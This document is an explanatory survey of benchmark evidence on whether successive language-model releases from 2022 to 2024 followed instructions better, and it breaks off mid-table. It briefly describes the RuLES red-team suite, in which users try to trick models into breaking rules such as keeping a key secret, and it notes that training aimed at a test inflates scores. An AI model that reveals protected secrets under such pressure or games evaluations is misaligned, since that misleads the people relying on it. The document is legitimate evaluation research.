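# Did language models get better at following instructions with each release? The evidence from 2022 to 2024

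## What instruction following means, how it is scored, and which models were released

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Since 2022 most people have encountered these models as assistants that respond to a typed request, called a prompt. Six lines of models make up most of the record from early 2022 to the end of 2024: GPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Llama from Meta, PaLM and its successor Gemini from Google, Mistral from Mistral AI, and Qwen from Alibaba. Each line went through several releases, and the developers generally presented the newer model as the better one. Whether the newer model also followed instructions more reliably is a narrower question, and the answer depends on what counts as following an instruction, how testers score it, and which releases there were to compare.

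### Obeying a request and knowing the answer

Instruction following means doing what a prompt explicitly asks, which is different from knowing the right answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and wants the entire reply in JSON, a format that programs can read. The reply "Sure! The capital of Australia is Canberra" is correct but breaks the instruction, while {"capital": "Sydney"} follows the instruction but is wrong. A person could still use the first reply, but a program that expects JSON would stop with an error on it and would accept the second reply despite the wrong answer.

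The two abilities also come largely from different stages of training. In pre-training, which comes first and takes nearly all the computing power, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and gains most of its knowledge. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. OpenAI states in its documentation page *davinci-002* that its base models "are not trained with instruction following". Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might produce explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it treats the request as a line from a web page and guesses at the pattern. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, answered that people went to the Moon, took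 pictures and sent them back so everyone could see.

Post-training is the further training that teaches a model to answer prompts and follow instructions. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts that customers had submitted, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 so that its outputs would score highly with the reward model. The whole procedure took less than 2 percent of the compute and data used in pre-training, so OpenAI thought of it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, with limited capacity to teach new ones.

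That small addition had a large effect. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Their preference is only loose evidence that the model followed instructions better, since raters may also reward truth or a pleasant tone. But the accompanying paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), also reports that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in the prompt more reliably.

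GPT-3 and InstructGPT have the same architecture and differ only in the fine-tuning on human data, so only post-training changed in that step. OpenAI then built text-davinci-002, the InstructGPT model of March 2022, on a different base model, code-davinci-002, which was trained on a blend of text and code. These details come from OpenAI's old model index, which has been withdrawn but is excerpted on scuttle.klotz.me. Differences between text-davinci-002 and its predecessor could therefore come from the new base model as well as from post-training.

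The two stages don't have to improve together. A developer can put a more knowledgeable base model through hurried post-training, or retrain an old one to follow instructions better without changing its knowledge. In 2022, OpenAI found that tuning GPT-3 on customers' requests alone made it worse at some academic language tasks. It called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing in a little of the original pre-training data. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found the opposite trade-off when it compared methods for picking a smaller, better set of post-training examples. The selected sets raised scores on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full set consistently scored higher on a test of instruction following.

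Outsiders can rarely tell which stage a release changed. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed the GPT line in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* and found research papers for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but only model pages, announcements and release notes for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

### IFEval and its scores

Many instructions have no clear test. For example, two readers can disagree over whether a reply has "a funny tone". Before 2023, testers mostly asked people to judge replies, which is slow and hard to repeat, or used another language model, whose mistakes then affect the score. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses only verifiable instructions, meaning those a short program can check for compliance. Its benchmark, IFEval, became a standard measure of instruction following.

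IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of verifiable instruction. Ten concern length or layout, such as a set number of words, sentences, paragraphs or bullet points, a title in double angle brackets, or output entirely in JSON. Others require or forbid certain words, set the language of the reply, require all capitals or all lowercase, specify the exact closing phrase, or ban commas. To build the prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to a base task such as writing an essay. They used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to rephrase the remaining prompts so that a model could not do well just by handling one wording. Then they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

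One of their examples shows how narrow the check is. The prompt asks for the name of the person who built the first artificial ice rink, the location and the year, and sets a limit of 487 words. The response gives John Gamgee, London, 1876, and passes, but the program checked only the word count. A response that named the wrong man and the wrong city, or left out the year, would also pass.

Each response is scored twice, strictly and loosely. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, which fails some responses unfairly. For example, if the prompt requires the closing words "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts them in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type prevent a match. Loose scoring therefore checks the original response and seven edited versions, which cover every combination of deleting the asterisks, the first line and the last line. It counts the instruction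 as followed if any version passes. A valid JSON answer beneath an introductory line such as "Here is the result" fails strict scoring but passes loose scoring. Zhou and colleagues point out that loose scoring can also pass responses that should fail, such as one that meets its word limit only after its first line is deleted. Having both scores helps in comparing releases, because a new version that has merely started opening with "Sure, here it is:" will lose more on the strict score than on the loose one.

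Zhou and colleagues also count in two ways. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of single instructions that the model followed. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. With strict and loose scoring that makes four numbers per model, and the first published set, in percent, was this:

| Score | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompts, strict | 76.89 | 43.07 |
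| Whole prompts, loose | 79.30 | 46.95 |
| Single instructions, strict | 83.57 | 55.76 |
| Single instructions, loose | 85.37 | 59.11 |

PaLM 2 S is the small version of Google's PaLM 2, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it can't be compared directly with GPT-4 because the models differ in size. They collected the PaLM responses in August 2023 and the GPT-4 responses in November. The figures are a 2023 baseline, and later models scored near the top of the scale.

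The same PaLM 2 S responses score 43 or 59 percent depending on which of the four scores is used. Many publications report a single number labeled only "IFEval", and they do not all use the same score. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of Chinese models, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* both give the average of the four. By that measure, GPT-4 would have 81.3 and PaLM 2 S 51.2. A reader who compared GPT-4's average with a successor's prompt-level strict score of 79 would see a decline, even though the prompt-level strict scores of the two models show a gain of two points.

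Prompt-level accuracy is lower because a prompt counts as failed if the model misses any of its instructions. If a prompt contains k instructions and the model follows each with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability p^k. A model that follows 90% of instructions would then follow every instruction in a five-instruction prompt 59% of the time (0.9^5 = 0.59). If failures are not independent, this figure could range from 50%, if no two failures ever occurred in the same response, to 90%, if they always occurred together.

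For IFEval the assumption seems tolerable. Solving for k from the strict scores gives 1.46 for GPT-4 and 1.44 for PaLM 2 S. Both values fall within IFEval's range of one to three instructions per prompt, and they nearly agree, as they should for two models that answered the same prompts. This rough check suggests that most of the gap between the two kinds of score comes from arithmetic.

The same arithmetic magnifies progress. If a new release raises p from 0.90 to 0.95, the score rises by five points on prompts with one instruction, but by 18 points, from 0.59 to 0.77, on prompts with five. A large gain on a test with many instructions per prompt and a small gain on IFEval may therefore reflect the same improvement in the model.

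### Families, tiers and snapshots

A family is the series of models that one developer releases under one name. PaLM and Gemini count as one family here because Google replaced PaLM with Gemini. Within a family, most developers offer several tiers, which differ in size or price. Meta labels its tiers by parameter count (Llama 3.1 came in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), while Anthropic has used the names Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from small to large, since Claude 3.

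Tiers matter because a comparison can cross them without anyone pointing it out. In *EUREKA*, a Microsoft study of 12 models, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) chose the most advanced models of each family. For Llama, these included the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which belong to the same tier. For Claude, they were Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the newer model belongs to a lower tier. Comparing these two can show whether Anthropic's best model had improved, but it mixes the effect of the new generation with that of the change in tier.

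A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model. The snapshot gpt-4-0613, for example, is dated June 13, 2023. Most users requested plain "gpt-4", and the provider chose which snapshot answered. In March 2023, OpenAI promised in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that the name gpt-3.5-turbo would always lead to its "recommended stable model" and announced a switch for April. The first switch came on June 27, when OpenAI moved both gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 to the June snapshots (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). Developers who wanted the old behavior could still request the March snapshots by their full names. OpenAI offered this option because most of its metrics had improved but some tasks might have got worse.

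An undated name could also refer to different snapshots on different services. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, where gpt-3.5-turbo is called gpt-35-turbo. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*, the default on Azure was still the March 2023 snapshot when the company scheduled a move to a newer one for November 2024. OpenAI had changed the default for its own customers in June 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI added chatgpt-4o-latest, a name that always referred to the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. A test result reported under a name like that can't be interpreted without a date. The IFEval paper gives only "GPT-4" and the month. If Zhou and colleagues used the undated name, they were testing the June snapshot.

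### The releases from 2022 to 2024

The table below lists the main releases by tier. The GPT rows come largely from OpenAI's *Changelog*, *Deprecations* and announcements. The date for text-davinci-003 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*. The rows for the other families give the month the developer announced each model, though access sometimes came later. For example, Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 and made it available in November.

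| Family | Tier | Releases | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | InstructGPT, largest size | text-davinci-001 (Jan 2022), -002 (Mar 2022), -003 (Nov 2022) | 3 |
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0301 (Mar 2023), 0613 (Jun 2023), 1106 (Nov 2023), 0125 (Feb 2024) | 4 |
| GPT | GPT-4 | 0314 (Mar 2023), 0613 (Jun 2023) | 2 |
| GPT | GPT-4 Turbo | 1106-preview (Nov 2023), 0125-preview (Jan 2024), 2024-04-09 (Apr 2024) | 3 |
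| GPT | GPT-4o | 2024-05-13 (May 2024), 2024-08-06 (Aug 2024), 2024-11-20 (Nov 2024) | 3 |
| GPT | GPT-4o mini | Jul 2024 | 1 |
| GPT | o1 | o1-preview (Sep 2024), o1 (Dec 2024) | 2 |
| GPT | o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 1 |
| Claude | Main model before Claude 3 | Claude 1 (Mar 2023), 2 (Jul 2023), 2.1 (Nov 2023) | 3 |
| Claude | Instant | 1 (Mar 2023), 1.2 (Aug 2023) | 2 |
| Claude | Haiku | 3 (Mar 2024), 3.5 (Oct 2024) | 2 |
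| Claude | Sonnet | 3 (Mar 2024), 3.5 (Jun 2024), 3.5 upgraded (Oct 2024) | 3 |
| Claude | Opus | 3 (Mar 2024) | 1 |
| Llama | 7 to 8 billion | Llama 2 (Jul 2023), 3 (Apr 2024), 3.1 (Jul 2024) | 3 |
| Llama | 70 billion | Llama 2 (Jul 2023), 3 (Apr 2024), 3.1 (Jul 2024), 3.3 (Dec 2024) | 4 |
| Llama | 405 billion | Llama 3.1 (Jul 2024) | 1 |
| PaLM and Gemini | PaLM 2 | May 2023 | 1 |
| PaLM and Gemini | Gemini Pro | 1.0 (Dec 2023), 1.5 (Feb 2024), 1.5 version 002 (Sep 2024) | 3 |
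| PaLM and Gemini | Gemini Flash | 1.5 (May 2024), 1.5 version 002 (Sep 2024), 2.0 experimental (Dec 2024) | 3 |
| Mistral | 7B Instruct | v0.1 (Sep 2023), v0.2 (Dec 2023), v0.3 (May 2024) | 3 |
| Mistral | Large | first version (Feb 2024), 2407 (Jul 2024), 2411 (Nov 2024) | 3 |
| Qwen | 7 billion | Qwen (Aug 2023), 1.5 (Feb 2024), 2 (Jun 2024), 2.5 (Sep 2024) | 4 |
| Qwen | 72 billion | Qwen (Nov 2023), 1.5 (Feb 2024), 2 (Jun 2024), 2.5 (Sep 2024) | 4 |

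The first LLaMA (February 2023) is not included because Meta released it only as base models. Some side lines, such as Mistral's Mixtral models and the small Llama 3.2 models, are also left out, as are minor revisions of the early Claude models.

The 23 tiers hold 59 releases. No tier has more than four, and five have just one. This gives 36 steps from one release to the next within a tier, with at most three in any single tier, which is very little data for inferring a trend.

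The count grows if one defines a tier more loosely. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were in turn OpenAI's leading general model, and together they have eight snapshots. But the product changed along the way. OpenAI priced GPT-4 Turbo at a third of GPT-4's rate for input and half its rate for output, and GPT-4o was cheaper again. The o1 models fit the sequence even less well, because OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning to reason through a problem at length. One can also count named generations across a whole family, which gives Claude five (1, 2, 2.1, 3 and 3.5) and Qwen four, but this ignores model size.

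Testers also cannot remeasure every release in the table. OpenAI shut down all three text-davinci models on January 4, 2024, and the first GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot that September. The IFEval paper is dated fifty days before the January shutdown, so testers had only that long to score the InstructGPT models on it. Anyone can download and keep Llama and Qwen models, so testers can still run the 2023 versions beside their successors under identical conditions.

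## What developers reported about their own new models

The first evidence that a new release followed instructions better usually came from the company that trained it. Developers could compare the old and new models before anyone else, and some also had paid graders and thousands of prompts from customers. But they also chose which comparisons to run and which to publish.

### Human preferences for InstructGPT and GPT-4

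OpenAI mainly tested InstructGPT by asking people which answers they preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points.

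GPT-3 was easy to beat because it was a base model, so OpenAI also tested it with text added before each prompt to get it to follow instructions. Two of the paper's authors each spent an hour searching for the best text. InstructGPT won 71% of the time (±4 points) against this version. The added text cut InstructGPT's lead over an even split by 40%, so a developer's choice of baseline can greatly affect the reported improvement.

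Customers had written the test prompts for an earlier InstructGPT model, and this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, according to the paper. But the results were similar when OpenAI used prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and when a second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, rated the outputs.

These preferences did not measure instruction following alone, since OpenAI had told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. But the contractors also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each response satisfied a constraint in the prompt, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less," and whether it failed to follow the correct instruction at all. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both, although OpenAI had to pool models of different sizes to get enough data. InstructGPT still had trouble with prompts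 that combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and with some single constraints, such as writing a summary in a set number of sentences.

These results measure what post-training added to a base model. A year later, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared two assistants. OpenAI took 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or the OpenAI API and generated one response to each with GPT-3.5 and another with GPT-4. Graders saw the responses in random order, without knowing which model had written each, and judged whether they were what the user would have wanted. They preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of the prompts.

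With that many prompts, the margin of error is only about 1.2 points either way, so the preference is real, but its cause is harder to establish. GPT-4 also answered far more knowledge questions correctly than GPT-3.5. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. Users who ask factual questions want correct answers, so graders would have favored GPT-4 for its accuracy alone. OpenAI presented the 70.2% as evidence that GPT-4 was better at following "user intent", but did not separately count how often each model met explicit constraints. This large comparison is therefore weaker evidence about instruction following in the narrow sense than the yes-or-no questions about InstructGPT.

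### Google's count of individual instructions

Google measured the narrower ability directly. For the test in *Gemini* (2023), it gave human raters a prompt, a model's response and a list of the separate instructions in the prompt, which ranged from one to dozens. The raters marked each instruction as followed or not. The prompts came from an internal collection that Google had designed to be difficult. These were the results, in percent:

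| Model | Instruction-level accuracy | Prompt-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, post-trained | 59.5 ± 3.0 | 25.5 ± 3.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 77.8 ± 2.0 | 38.5 ± 3.6 |
| Gemini Ultra | 87.4 ± 1.4 | 54.1 ± 3.7 |

If the margins are 95% intervals, the test had about 700 prompts, and the differences between the models are too large to be explained by chance.

Only the step from PaLM 2 to Gemini Pro is a change of generation, since Pro and Ultra belong to the same one. Prompt-level accuracy more than doubled from PaLM 2 to Ultra, but 15.6 of the 28.6 points came from the move from Pro to the larger Ultra. The gain from PaLM 2 to Pro may not be due to the new generation alone either. Google calls the baseline only "a post-trained PaLM 2 model", without giving its size. Elsewhere in the report, it compares Gemini with a PaLM 2 system that had an older post-training recipe, so the recipe may have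 changed here too.

On single instructions, the change of generation from PaLM 2 to Pro brought a gain of 18.3 points, compared with 9.6 for the change of tier from Pro to Ultra. On whole prompts, the change of tier brought the larger gain, 15.6 points compared with 13.0. The order differs because of prompts with many instructions. If a prompt contained ten instructions and a model followed each independently at its average rate, PaLM 2 would satisfy the whole prompt 0.6% of the time, Pro 8% and Ultra 26%. On such prompts, a model has to be fairly reliable on single instructions before further gains show up in its whole-prompt score.

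Google also trained its models specifically to follow instructions. For instructions that a program can check, such as a word count, it generated artificial training examples and edited the responses until they complied. This is a reasonable way to improve a model, but if Google's internal test contained many instructions of the same kinds, its results would overstate how well the models followed other kinds. Outsiders can't check what the test contained because its prompts are private.

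### IFEval scores for Llama and Qwen

From late 2023, developers could use IFEval, a public test that anyone could repeat. Meta and Alibaba both used it but reported the results differently. Meta averages the four IFEval scores, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the strict prompt-level score, which is usually the lowest of the four. The figures below for Llama 3 and 3.1 come from *Llama 3.1 8B*, Meta's download page for the model, and the figure for Llama 3.3 comes from Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024). The last Qwen score comes from *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which repeats the earlier figure for Qwen2 and so presumably uses the same method as the Qwen2 report.

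| Tier | IFEval score reported | Results in order of release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | Average of four | Llama 3: 76.8; Llama 3.1: 80.4 |
| Llama, 70 billion | Average of four | Llama 3: 82.9; Llama 3.1: 87.5; Llama 3.3: 92.1 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | Whole prompts, strict | Qwen1.5: 55.8; Qwen2: 77.6; Qwen2.5: 84.1 |

Scores rose at all five steps. The rows for Llama and Qwen can't be compared with each other, because Meta and Alibaba reported different scores for the same model. Llama 3 70B has 82.9 in Meta's table and 77.3 in Alibaba's, and the difference in scoring could account for most or all of the gap. Comparing Meta's 82.9 with Alibaba's 77.6 for Qwen2-72B would put Llama about five points ahead, but in Alibaba's test Qwen was ahead by 0.3 points, which is about two prompts out of 541.

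The step from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest case of instruction following improving on its own. IFEval rose by 4.6 points while MMLU stayed at 86.0. Meta lists the same training time for both models (7 million GPU hours), the same approximate amount of pre-training data and the same data cutoff date, so it probably kept the base model and improved the post-training. Llama 3.3 70B also scored higher on IFEval than Llama 3.1 405B (88.6), a model almost six times as large.

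The largest gain, almost 22 points, came between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2. Size doesn't explain it, since Alibaba also tested a 110-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, which scored 57.5, only 1.7 points above the 72-billion version. Alibaba assumed that the gain came from both a better base model and better post-training data and methods, but it did not separate their effects.

Another developer's results also support Meta's numbers. *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of Brazilian models, includes prompt-level scores for three sizes of Llama 3.1. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 83.1 strict and 87.9 loose, an average of 85.5. Meta's 87.5 is two points higher, as expected, because its average also includes the more lenient instruction-level scores. The differences for the other two sizes are nearly the same. Balachandran and colleagues also found a significant gain from Llama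 3 to 3.1 at 70 billion parameters. There is little reason to suspect that Meta inflated its scores.

An accurate score can still give too favorable a picture if the developer trained the model on the kinds of instruction the test contains. For Qwen2.5, Alibaba had language models write instructions, programs to check whether responses followed them, and tests for those programs. It then generated responses, ran the checks and trained the model on those that passed. Later in post-training, it used the same checks to sort responses into good and bad ones so that the model could learn from the contrast. This training method is very close to IFEval's own design.

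Alibaba tried to keep test data out of training. It removed any training text that shared at least 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a test item, in the same order, if these made up at least 60% of the shorter text. This filter would catch copied prompts but not a newly written prompt that asks for a different essay with a different word limit. The rise from 77.6 to 84.1 may therefore partly reflect practice with the kinds of instruction that programs can check. Only a test with unfamiliar kinds of instruction could show how much of the gain carries over to them.

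### Weaknesses that developers admitted

Developers sometimes reported poor results. Alibaba wrote that Qwen2-7B "greatly falls behind" Llama 3 8B in instruction following and promised better post-training data. Its next model of that size, Qwen2.5-7B, beat its rivals except on IFEval. The two new models in *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* beat their predecessor on IFEval but scored below cheaper models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

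The frankest account is from Microsoft, whose small Phi models are outside the six main lines. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) compared phi-4 with phi-3 at the same size, 14 billion parameters. The score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, rose from 44.6 to 80.4. The score on IFEval rose from 57.9 to 63.0, while Qwen2.5 at the same size scored 78.7. They called this "a real weakness of our model" and said that strict instruction following had not been a focus of the artificial training data.

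Microsoft also published phi-4's scores from the middle of post-training, which developers rarely do. After the first stage, in which phi-4 learned to imitate good answers, it scored 66.2 on IFEval. Microsoft then trained it on pairs of responses, with one marked as better, and the score fell to 63.0, a loss of about 17 prompts out of 541. Over the same period, its score on ArenaHard, a test in which a GPT-4 model judges the answers, rose from 56.7 to 75.4.

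The way Microsoft chose the pairs may explain the loss. In one round, the better response was the one more likely to lead to a correct solution. In the other, GPT-4o graded responses for accuracy, style and detail. Neither method gave much weight to whether a response kept to a word limit or a format. The model also scored 63.0 with either round alone.

If training can make a judge like a model's answers much better while the model follows explicit instructions slightly less often, then the earlier 70.2% preference for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 doesn't show that GPT-4 followed explicit instructions more often. It probably did, given the size of the other improvements.

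Llama 3.3 70B had the highest IFEval score in the main table of Phi-4's report, 89.3, but it scored about ten points lower on mathematics and coding tests than Meta had reported. Abdin and colleagues suspected that their testing software required a strict answer format that Llama models had particular trouble following. If they were right, a model can do very well on IFEval's 25 types of instruction and still fail to follow a format that the benchmark does not include.

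### Missing comparisons and missing declines

Meta's and Alibaba's figures cover five of the 36 steps between releases in the same tier. OpenAI's preference tests and Google's internal test also compare generations, but across different tiers or products. None of these results covers the smaller updates, such as the one from GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot to its June snapshot. Users received those updates under an unchanged name, so that was when they most needed to know whether anything had got worse.

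None of these comparisons shows a new model following instructions less well than its predecessor. Meta did report several declines on other tests, in the same table as its IFEval gains. The 8B model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 34.6 with Llama 3 to 30.4 with Llama 3.1, and the 70B model's score on a coding test fell from 81.7 to 80.5. A company that repeats the same tests at each release has less room to select favorable results than one that devises a new comparison each time, as OpenAI did between InstructGPT and GPT-4.

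Selection also matters less when the gain is large. A developer choosing among several tests and scoring methods could probably find a two-point gain for a model that hadn't improved, but could hardly find one as large as the 22 points between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that models with large gains did improve, while the evidence for the gains of four or five points within the Llama line depends more on the outside checks.

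Outsiders could not easily check OpenAI's comparisons. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) notes that the exam results in the GPT-4 report were difficult to replicate because OpenAI had not released the data sets. On the paper's own exam, the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT earned 24 of 40 points, 3.5 more than the older version. The comparison based on 5,214 user prompts is also difficult to replicate, because OpenAI did not release the prompts, which it had good privacy reasons to withhold.

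By 2025, OpenAI was advertising instruction following as a separate improvement. According to Afridi and colleagues, it announced GPT-4.1 that year with improvements in coding, instruction following and the handling of long texts. They count GPT-4.1 among the models without a full technical report, and find that OpenAI has tended to share less detail for research purposes about its newer models.

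## Independent tests that ran many versions side by side

The developers did not compare most releases with the ones immediately before them. Outside researchers could fill some of these gaps by sending the same prompts to old and new versions at about the same time and scoring every reply with the same program. In these tests, most new versions did at least as well as the old ones, but the results also include the first clear declines.

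### How RuLES checks whether a model keeps to a rule

The most useful of these tests for comparing versions is RuLES. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to measure whether a model keeps to rules given at the start of a conversation. For example, a shoe store might want its assistant to decline questions unrelated to its products. The scores below come from a revised version of March 2024, which added the Claude 3 models.

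RuLES has 14 scenarios, modeled on computer security and children's games, with 19 rules in total. Nine are prohibitions, which Mu and colleagues call "harmless" rules, and ten are requirements, which they call "helpful" rules. In one scenario, the model receives a secret key and must not repeat it to the user.

A program of a few lines checks each reply by comparing text. For a prohibition, it looks for the exact forbidden string, so if the password is "Open Sesame", a reply containing "open sesame" passes. For a requirement, it ignores punctuation and spacing, so "thank you." satisfies a rule that requires "Thank you!". Like IFEval, RuLES uses only verifiable instructions. Nothing in an IFEval prompt conflicts with the instruction, but in most RuLES conversations the user later tries to get the model to break the rule.

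The 1,695 test cases form three suites. In the Benign suite (475 cases), the rest of the conversation is unrelated to the rules. In the Basic suite (475), the user directly asks the model to break a rule, and in the Redteam suite (745), the user mostly tries to trick it into doing so. Mu and colleagues calculated the pass rate for prohibitions and for requirements in each suite, rescaled these six rates to a 0–10 scale, and averaged them. Because the six groups count equally but differ in size, a difference of 0.1 in the final score corresponds to between 14 and 23 test cases.

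### Four gains and two declines

In the standard setup, the rules are in the first user message, followed by a prewritten reply in which the model agrees to comply. The table gives scores for the models that have a predecessor or successor in the test. The last two columns are averages over the three suites, calculated from the published group scores.

| Model | Released | RuLES score | Prohibitions | Requirements |
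|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0301 | Mar 2023 | 5.78 | 7.53 | 4.03 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | Jun 2023 | 6.80 | 8.49 | 5.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | Nov 2023 | 7.81 | 9.00 | 6.63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0125 | Feb 2024 | 7.56 | 8.49 | 6.63 |
| GPT-4 Turbo 1106-preview | Nov 2023 | 9.36 | 9.61 | 9.11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo 0125-preview | Jan 2024 | 9.39 | 9.65 | 9.12 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | Aug 2023 | 7.88 | 8.48 | 7.29 |
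| Claude 2 | Jul 2023 | 6.79 | 7.09 | 6.50 |
| Claude 2.1 | Nov 2023 | 6.87 | 7.15 | 6.59 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Mar 2024 | 6.27 | 6.05 | 6.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 8.51 | 9.19 | 7.82 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Sep 2023 | 4.90 | 6.31 | 3.49 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Dec 2023 | 3.76 | 5.74 | 1.79 |

The table contains six steps within a tier, and none of them is among the five that Meta and Alibaba reported. Scores rose at four steps and fell at two, but two of the gains were smaller than 0.1. Mu and colleagues list no scores for the original GPT-4 snapshots, so RuLES provides no evidence on whether GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023.

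GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about a point at each of its first two updates and then lost a quarter of a point. The loss came entirely from prohibitions, which the last snapshot broke more often in all three suites. Its average score for requirements did not change, although it did better than its predecessor in ordinary conversations and worse when the user tried to trick it. The decline also appeared when Mu and colleagues put the rules in the system message, a separate field for a developer's standing instructions. In that setup, the score fell from 8.30 to 7.90, again because of prohibitions alone. This rules out a quirk of one prompt format, but it is not independent confirmation because the test cases were the same.

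Which version of GPT-4 Turbo scored higher depended on the prompt format. The newer preview scored 0.03 higher with the rules in a user message (9.39 to 9.36) and 0.01 lower with the rules in the system message (9.53 to 9.54). Each gap amounts to a handful of test cases. The two versions differed more within individual suites. With the rules in a user message, the newer one failed eight more of the 250 requirement cases in the Basic suite but 14 fewer of the 390 in the Redteam suite. Both versions scored close to the top of the scale, so a real improvement would be hard to detect.

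Mistral 7B Instruct had the largest decline, 1.14 points. More than half of it came from requirements in the Benign suite, where version 0.2 failed to do what the rule called for in 98 more of the 250 cases than version 0.1. Nobody in these conversations asked the model to break a rule, so greater gullibility can't explain this part of the decline.

The Claude results are harder to interpret because the trend depends on which Claude 3 model is treated as the successor to Claude 2.1. Claude 2.1 was barely ahead of Claude 2. Of the two Claude 3 models in the table, Opus scored 1.64 points above Claude 2.1 and Sonnet scored 0.60 below it. Sonnet was weakest at keeping prohibitions when the user directly asked it to break them (3.42, against 5.24 for Claude 2.1).

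Claude Instant 1.2, Anthropic's lighter and cheaper model, beat Claude 2.1 by a full point, though it was three months older. It was much better at resisting requests to break the rules. But in the Benign suite it met fewer of the requirements than Claude 2.1 (8.08 against 9.56), so a business whose customers never try to get around the rules might have preferred Claude 2.1.

### Influences that a side-by-side test leaves in place

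Testing all versions together rules out several explanations that complicate the developers' figures. Mu and colleagues used the same test cases and checking program for every model, and chose neither to favor a product of their own. To minimize the role of chance, they also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, though some commercial models still gave varying outputs.

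Without that precaution, chance can greatly affect the results. Mu and colleagues ran the base version of Llama 2 7B 32 times on every test case with high randomness. It passed 224 cases every time, failed 266 every time, and had mixed results on the other 1,205.

RuLES does not control for model size or price. OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the sizes of these models, and a new version may be smaller and cheaper to run than the last. RuLES can therefore show whether the model sold under a given name followed rules better or worse than before, but not whether the developer had got better at training models to follow them.

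Prompt format also affects scores, and can matter as much as a new version. Moving the rules to the system message raised the scores of GPT models by up to 0.5 points and lowered those of some Claude and Llama 2 chat models by up to 0.3. Claude 3 Opus led the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.7 points when the rules were in a user message, but both scored 8.30 when the rules were in the system message. The system-message setup also omits the prewritten reply in which the model agrees to comply, so the placement of the rules may not explain all of these differences.

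A small amount of targeted training had a much larger effect than either. Mu and colleagues trained three small chat models on 475 examples resembling the Basic suite, in which the model declines a request to break a rule. Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 4.33 to 8.28, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 from 4.90 to 8.72, and v0.2 from 3.76 to 6.98. These gains are about three times the biggest change between versions in the table. Mu and colleagues warn that such training makes the benchmark useless for measuring how well a model handles new tasks. These results also mean that a gap of a point between two releases could come from a few hundred examples in one developer's post-training data.

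### Base models that kept rules better than chat models

On RuLES, the official chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's open Gemma models scored below the base models they were made from, even though post-training is supposed to teach a model to follow instructions.

| Model | Base: score | Chat: score | Base: requirements | Chat: requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.11 | 4.33 | 3.40 | 0.97 |
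| Llama 2 13B | 5.38 | 4.36 | 3.31 | 1.39 |
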